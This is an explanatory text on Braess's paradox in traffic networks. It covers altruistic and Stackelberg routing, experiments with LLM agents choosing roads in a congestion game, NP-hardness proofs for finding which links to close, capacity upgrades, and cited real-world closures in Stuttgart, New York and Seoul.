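Their delay functions show why. With no altruistic vehicles, every trip takes about 13.89 and nobody uses the direct link. An altruistic vehicle takes it anyway, because total travel time would fall if nobody else changed routes. But for every 100 vehicles that switch to the direct link, about 22 more human drivers take the route over the bridge. Each altruistic vehicle's trip therefore takes about 4.41 longer, while everyone else together saves only about 4.38. In this example, though, total travel time never rises more than about 0.1% above its starting level.

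Yi and Wei prove a theorem for linear delays that covers small altruistic shares in the same situation, where the altruistic vehicles are drawn to a route that no driver uses. Total delay rises if these vehicles lose more time than the drivers save after readjusting.

Putting the fleet under one planner doesn't by itself fix the problem, which is a failure to anticipate how drivers will respond. Yi and Wei show that, with convex delays, a planner that takes the drivers' routes as given produces the same outcome as when each vehicle decides alone. A Stackelberg controller would predict the drivers' response and could leave its vehicles on their old routes.

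A little altruism from every user can limit delay more than complete altruism from only some. Bonifaci and colleagues cite a result by Chen and Kempe in which every user gives some weight β to the average delay of all users and the rest to their own. The price of anarchy is then at most 1/β on any network, under a mild condition on the delays. If even a small fixed share of users is completely selfish, no such bound exists, because nothing the other users do can guarantee one on networks with many bottlenecks. This favours giving every AI agent some concern for others over relying on one well-behaved fleet.

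### Steering agents by message

On real roads, a central authority rarely fixes anyone's route. *Bridging the user equilibrium and the system optimum in static traffic assignment* (2021) describes the controlled share as the travellers who comply with routing advice. Ezaki and colleagues' two-road game with GPT-5.4 mini gives some evidence on whether AI agents would comply.

In one version with 20 agents, some received the tip along with a warning that others would switch, and the rest saw only the previous day's travel times. The average trip took 71 minutes with no agents warned, 65 with 5 warned, 69 with 10, 80 with 15 and 95 with all 20.

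Warning a few agents helped because it offset the bias of the others. About 70% of agents who saw only the travel times chose the road that had been less crowded, which was too many, while only about 4% of warned agents did. If about 30% of agents get the warning, about half of all agents should choose each road. But the split still varied from day to day by more than expected from this calculation, so the average travel time never got down to the 60 minutes of an even split.

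Warning agents is much weaker than controlling their routes. A controller that assigns five agents to a road knows where those five will be, but a planner who only warns them has to know how the model reacts to the wording and how the unwarned agents behave, both of which can change with the model. Without the warning, only about 26% of Claude Haiku 4.5 agents took the recommended road, and adding it cut this to 13%, further from an even split.

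Changing the message can also set off a new swing. When Ezaki and colleagues replaced the warning with plain travel times halfway through a run, at least 96% of the agents immediately took the emptier road and jammed it. Travel times took several more rounds to come down.

A warning message also doesn't remove the incentive to switch roads. The warned agents passed up large savings by staying on the crowded road, even when the game ran to 100 rounds. An operator who noticed this could tell its agent to ignore the warning. The theory of Stackelberg routing assumes that controlled users can't do this.

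In mixed groups of people and AI agents, the people chose the roads a good controller would have assigned them, without being directed. All the players got the tip and the warning, and the agents almost never took the recommended road. With 5 agents among 20 players, people and agents both averaged about 61 minutes. With 10 agents, the agents averaged 67 minutes and the people 57.

In the groups of 15 agents and 5 people described earlier, the people took the emptier road 91% of the time, so they averaged 44 minutes while the agents averaged 80. The users who stuck to a predictable pattern were therefore worse off, as the controlled users are in Braess's network. Controlling the five people's routes would hardly have helped the group as a whole, because the best possible average with all 15 agents on one road is 70 minutes, and these groups averaged 71.

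## Removing links: why the harmful ones are hard to find

A planner can remove a harmful link without using payments or controlling anyone's route. Removal works only if users then settle near the new equilibrium, and some of the GPT-4o agents tested by Goodyear and colleagues did not. On a large network, the planner also has to work out which links to close.

A planner is given a network with a delay function for every link and a fixed amount of traffic going from one start to one end. The planner must choose which links to keep open so that the equilibrium travel time is as low as possible.

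Checking the effect of removing any given set of links is easy. *Selfish Routing and the Price of Anarchy* (Roughgarden, 2007) explains that the equilibrium minimises a convex function of the traffic, and standard methods find such a minimum quickly. But there can be too many sets to check. Each link can be open or closed, so a network with m links has 2ᵐ possible subnetworks. That is 32 for the five links of Braess's network, about a billion for 30 links and more than 10³⁰ for 100.

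### How much closing links can save

The Braess ratio is the equilibrium travel time in the full network divided by the lowest equilibrium travel time that deleting links can give. It never exceeds the price of anarchy, because any traffic pattern in a subnetwork is also possible in the full network, so its average travel time can't be lower than that of the optimal flow. With linear delays, the Braess ratio is therefore at most 4/3, which Braess's own network reaches.

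With arbitrary delays the price of anarchy has no upper limit, but the Braess ratio is still at most n/2 (rounded down) in a network with n nodes. Removing k links can cut the equilibrium travel time by a factor of at most k + 1, so removing a single link can at best halve it.

Roughgarden's "Braess graphs" reach both limits. The k = 3 graph has eight nodes (a start, an end, V1 to V3 and W1 to W3) and carries three units of traffic.

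| Links | Delay with 3/4 unit of traffic | Delay with 1 unit of traffic |
|---|---|---|
| V1→W1, V2→W2, V3→W3 | 0 | 0 |
| start→W3, V3→W2, V2→W1, V1→end | 1 | 1 |
| start→V3, W1→end | 0 | 1 |
| start→V2, W2→end | 0 | 2 |
| start→V1, W3→end | 0 | 3 |

In the full network, one unit of traffic goes through V1 and W1, one through V2 and W2, and one through V3 and W3. These routes take 3 + 0 + 1, 2 + 0 + 2 and 1 + 0 + 3, so each takes 4. Every other route also takes 4, so nobody gains by switching.

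Closing the three links in the first row leaves four routes, each with exactly one link that always takes 1. The traffic spreads out to 3/4 unit per route, the steep links take no time, and everyone's travel time falls from 4 to 1. Closing just one link couldn't have brought it below 2, so a planner who tests closures one at a time could miss much of the gain.

Savings this large are possible only when delays rise steeply with traffic. If the delays are polynomials of degree p with no negative coefficients, the largest possible Braess ratio grows only about as fast as p/log p. But the paradox can be far worse when two groups of users have different origins and destinations. Lin, Roughgarden, Tardos and Walkover built networks where adding one link raises the two groups' travel times from 1 and 0 to roughly the (n − 1)th and nth Fibonacci numbers, where n is proportional to the size of the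 network. For n = 20, those numbers are 4,181 and 6,765.

### Why no fast method beats doing nothing

When delays are linear, leaving every link open keeps travel times within a factor of 4/3 of those in the best subnetwork. Roughgarden (2002) proved in *Selfish Routing* that, unless P = NP, no method can guarantee a better factor if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the network's size.

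His proof starts from a problem about paths. Take a network of one-way links and pick four of its nodes, s₁, s₂, t₁ and t₂. Is there a path from s₁ to t₁ and another from s₂ to t₂ that share no node? Fortune, Hopcroft and Wyllie had shown that this question is NP-hard. Roughgarden turned it into a routing problem:

1. Give every link in the network a delay of zero.
2. Add a start, with a link to s₁ that always takes 1 and a link to s₂ that takes x.
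3. Add an end, with a link from t₁ that takes x and a link from t₂ that always takes 1.
4. Send one unit of traffic from the start to the end.

If the answer is yes, the planner can close every inner link that isn't on one of the two paths. This leaves two separate routes, each with one link that takes x and one that takes 1, like Braess's network without the bridge. The traffic splits evenly and every trip takes 3/2.

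If the answer is no, every subnetwork that still connects the start to the end has an equilibrium travel time of 2. There are three cases:

- **Some path leads from s₂ to t₁.** This path acts as the bridge. If everyone takes it, both of the x links are full and take 1 each, for a total of 2. All four outer links now take 1, so every other route also takes 2 and nobody gains by switching.
- **No path leads from s₂ to t₁, but one leads from s₁ to t₁ or from s₂ to t₂.** Both can't exist. Since the answer is no, they would share a node, and a user could follow the second path to that node and the first path from there, which would lead from s₂ to t₁. Suppose only the path from s₁ to t₁ exists. Every route then begins with the link to s₁, which takes 1. If everyone continues to t₁, the last link is full and takes 1, the same as the link from t₂. Everyone takes 2. If only the path from s₂ to t₂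 exists, every route ends with the link from t₂, and the same reasoning gives 2.
- **The only paths lead from s₁ to t₂.** Both outer links always take 1, so everyone takes 2.

A fast method that always came within a factor of 1.3 of the best subnetwork would answer the question about paths. It would return a subnetwork with a travel time of at most 1.3 × 3/2 = 1.95 in a "yes" case and at least 2 in a "no" case, so computing that subnetwork's equilibrium would show which case holds. The same argument works for any factor below 4/3.

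Even the most severe cases of the paradox are hard to recognise. If no path leads from s₂ to t₁, the question about paths is easy, because the two paths can't meet and a planner can look for each one separately. In all the hard cases, then, the full network has a travel time of 2, and it is NP-hard to tell whether closing links can cut this by a quarter or can't reduce it at all.

With arbitrary delays, leaving the network alone guarantees a factor of n/2 (rounded down), and Roughgarden proved that no fast method can improve on this either unless P = NP. The proof uses the problem of splitting a list of whole numbers into two groups with equal sums. It replaces each zero-delay link of a Braess graph with a bundle of parallel links, one for each number, with capacities equal to the numbers. The planner has to keep exactly half of each bundle's capacity, because keeping less causes a traffic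 jam and keeping more brings back the bad equilibrium.

Cole and colleagues used the construction with two paths to show that the best unrefunded tolls are also hard to find when delays are linear. The proof needs a further step for tolls, because they can discourage the use of a link without closing it. Traffic might therefore use both a path from s₁ to t₁ and a path from s₂ to t₂. In a "no" case, these paths share a node. Users who come through s₁ incur a cost of at least 1 to reach that node, and at equilibrium nobody on the other path reaches it at a lower cost. Users who leave through t₂ then incur a cost of at least 1 more, so user cost is at least 2 whatever the tolls. Cole and colleagues expected most of the results for nonlinear delays to apply to tolls too, but couldn't verify the details.

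### Networks where the search is easier

These proofs concern the worst case. A network with 20 links has roughly one million subnetworks, and a computer can check them all. A city considering only ten streets for closure has 1,024 combinations to test, however large the rest of its road network is.

Some networks are immune to the paradox because of their shape. For networks of two-way links with one start and one end, *Network Topology and the Efficiency of Equilibrium* (Milchtaich, 2006) proves that the paradox can't occur if the network is series-parallel, meaning that no two routes cross the same link in opposite directions. Every other network of this kind contains a copy of Braess's network, and some choice of link delays will produce the paradox on it.

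Street grids generally fail this test. Two adjacent blocks are enough to fail it, because on a trip between opposite corners, one route can take the middle street north and another can take it south. But failing the test shows only that the paradox is possible. Chung, Young and Zhao note in *Braess's Paradox in Expanders* that the test is therefore little use for recognising the paradox in practice, where the delays are given.

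When every delay is linear and rises with traffic, a planner can quickly test whether closing links would remove all of the inefficiency. NTUA's *Improving Selfish Routing* (2020), a set of lecture slides, presents this test by Fotakis, Kaporis and Spirakis. The planner computes the optimal flow, closes the links it leaves empty, and checks whether that flow is an equilibrium on the remaining links. If it is, these closures remove all of the inefficiency; otherwise, no set of closures can.

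The test can't detect partial improvements, and a small change to Roughgarden's construction shows that these remain hard to find. The change adds a tiny delay to every link, in proportion to its traffic, so that all delays rise with traffic. In a "yes" case, the travel time in the best subnetwork is still barely more than 3/2. In a "no" case, the added delays affect users just as tolls would, so by Cole and colleagues' argument the travel time in every subnetwork is still at least 2. Guaranteeing any factor below 4/3 is therefore still NP-hard.

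The fast test also assumes that users care about the total delay along their route. In some data networks, only the slowest link on the route matters. *On the Hardness of Network Design for Bottleneck Routing Games* (Fotakis, Kaporis and colleagues, 2012) proves that for such users, even recognising the networks that closing links can fully fix is NP-hard, although all delays are linear and rise with traffic.

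### How common the paradox is

Several results suggest that the paradox isn't rare. According to *Braess' Paradox in a Generalised Traffic Network* (2012), Steinberg and Zangwill showed that, under reasonable assumptions, it is about as likely to occur as not.

Valiant and Roughgarden studied large random networks. In one of their models, each possible link exists with probability p. With probability q, a link's delay equals the amount of traffic on it; otherwise its delay is always 1. They proved that, at some level of traffic, the Braess ratio is almost certainly at least (4 − 3pq)/(3 − 2pq). If p and q are both 1/2, the ratio is at least 1.3, so closing the right links would cut travel time by at least 23%.

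The paradox arises in these networks for much the same reason as in Braess's. The middle of the network has so many lightly used paths that crossing it takes almost no time, so it acts as one large bridge. A better subnetwork splits the middle into separate groups of nodes and closes the links between the groups, so that users can't combine a congestible link near the start with another near the end.

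Chung and colleagues extended the result to "expanders", networks where every group of nodes, up to a certain size, has many neighbours outside the group. They cite evidence that the internet and power grids have this property. Their theorem also requires the start and the end to have about the same number of links.

In all of this work on large networks, though, the theorems guarantee the paradox only at some particular level of traffic. On Braess's four-node network, the bridge slows everyone down only when traffic is between 2/3 and 2 units. With less traffic it makes everyone faster, and with more nobody uses it. A road that slows everyone down at rush hour may be useful at night, which is a reason to prefer a variable toll to a permanent closure.

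A random network's well-connected middle also makes good closures easier to find. In *Resolving Braess's Paradox in Random Networks*, Fotakis, Kaporis and colleagues (2016) replace the middle with direct zero-delay links between the neighbours of the start and the neighbours of the end, find a good subnetwork of this simpler network, and translate it back to the original. With linear delays, the resulting travel time is almost always close to that of the best subnetwork. The method is fast if the network is sparse and traffic grows very slowly with the network's size. It guarantees only an approximate equilibrium, in which some users could still save a little time by switching routes.

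### Adding capacity everywhere

A planner who can't identify the harmful links could instead improve every link. Bonifaci and colleagues show that if links behave like queues, doubling every capacity is enough to match or beat the optimal flow in the original network.

The guarantee follows from a theorem of Roughgarden and Tardos: total travel time at equilibrium is never higher than in the optimal flow for twice as much traffic. The proof has three steps:

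1. Raise each link's delay, wherever it is lower, to its level at equilibrium. Every route now takes at least the equilibrium travel time, so twice the traffic spends at least twice the equilibrium total.
2. On any link, this change adds at most the total time that users spend there at equilibrium. Over all links, it adds at most the equilibrium total.
3. Without the change, twice the traffic therefore still spends at least the equilibrium total.

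In the queueing model, a link with capacity u carrying traffic x has delay 1/(u − x). Doubling the capacity changes the delay to 1/(2u − x), which is half the delay the old link would have with half the traffic. The total travel time after doubling is therefore the same as the old network's equilibrium total with half the traffic. By the theorem, that is no more than the old network's optimal total with all the traffic.

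Doubling capacity works better for data networks than for roads. Doubling a server's speed halves the delay even when the server is idle, but adding a lane doesn't shorten the trip on an empty road. If doubling capacity only lets each link carry twice the traffic with the same travel time, the same argument shows that total travel time is at most twice the old optimum.

Upgrading only some links can make trips longer. In an example from Milchtaich, a planner improves the middle road of Braess's network so that its travel time falls from 15 + 2x minutes to 1 + 6x. Everyone's trip then takes 21 minutes instead of 20.

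Choosing where to spend a limited budget for improving a network is also hard. In *The Network Improvement Problem for Equilibrium Routing*, Bhaskar, Ligett and Schulman (2018) proved that with linear delays, guaranteeing a result within a factor smaller than 4/3 of the best possible is again NP-hard. But they found a fast method that guarantees a factor of 4/3, and another that comes as close as desired to the best result on series-parallel networks.

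### Road closures in practice

The NTUA slides list three cities often cited as real examples of the paradox, including Stuttgart and New York. In Stuttgart, traffic worsened after a new road opened in 1969 and improved once the city closed it. In New York, traffic improved when the city closed 42nd Street on Earth Day 1990. That day was a Sunday, so a comparison with ordinary weekdays would be weak evidence of the closure's effect.

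The third example is Seoul, which demolished the Cheonggyecheon Freeway to restore the river beneath it. In the blog post *Braess's paradox*, Rickard reports that the freeway carried 168,000 cars a day and that travel times improved after its removal.

Faster traffic alone doesn't demonstrate the paradox. The remaining traffic could speed up even if the freeway had been useful, because some of those drivers might have switched to public transport, travelled at other times or stopped making the trip. Rickard writes that traffic volume stayed roughly the same, which would count against this explanation, but cites no measurements. Demonstrating the paradox would require comparing travel times for the same trips before and after the closure, with the same number of people driving.
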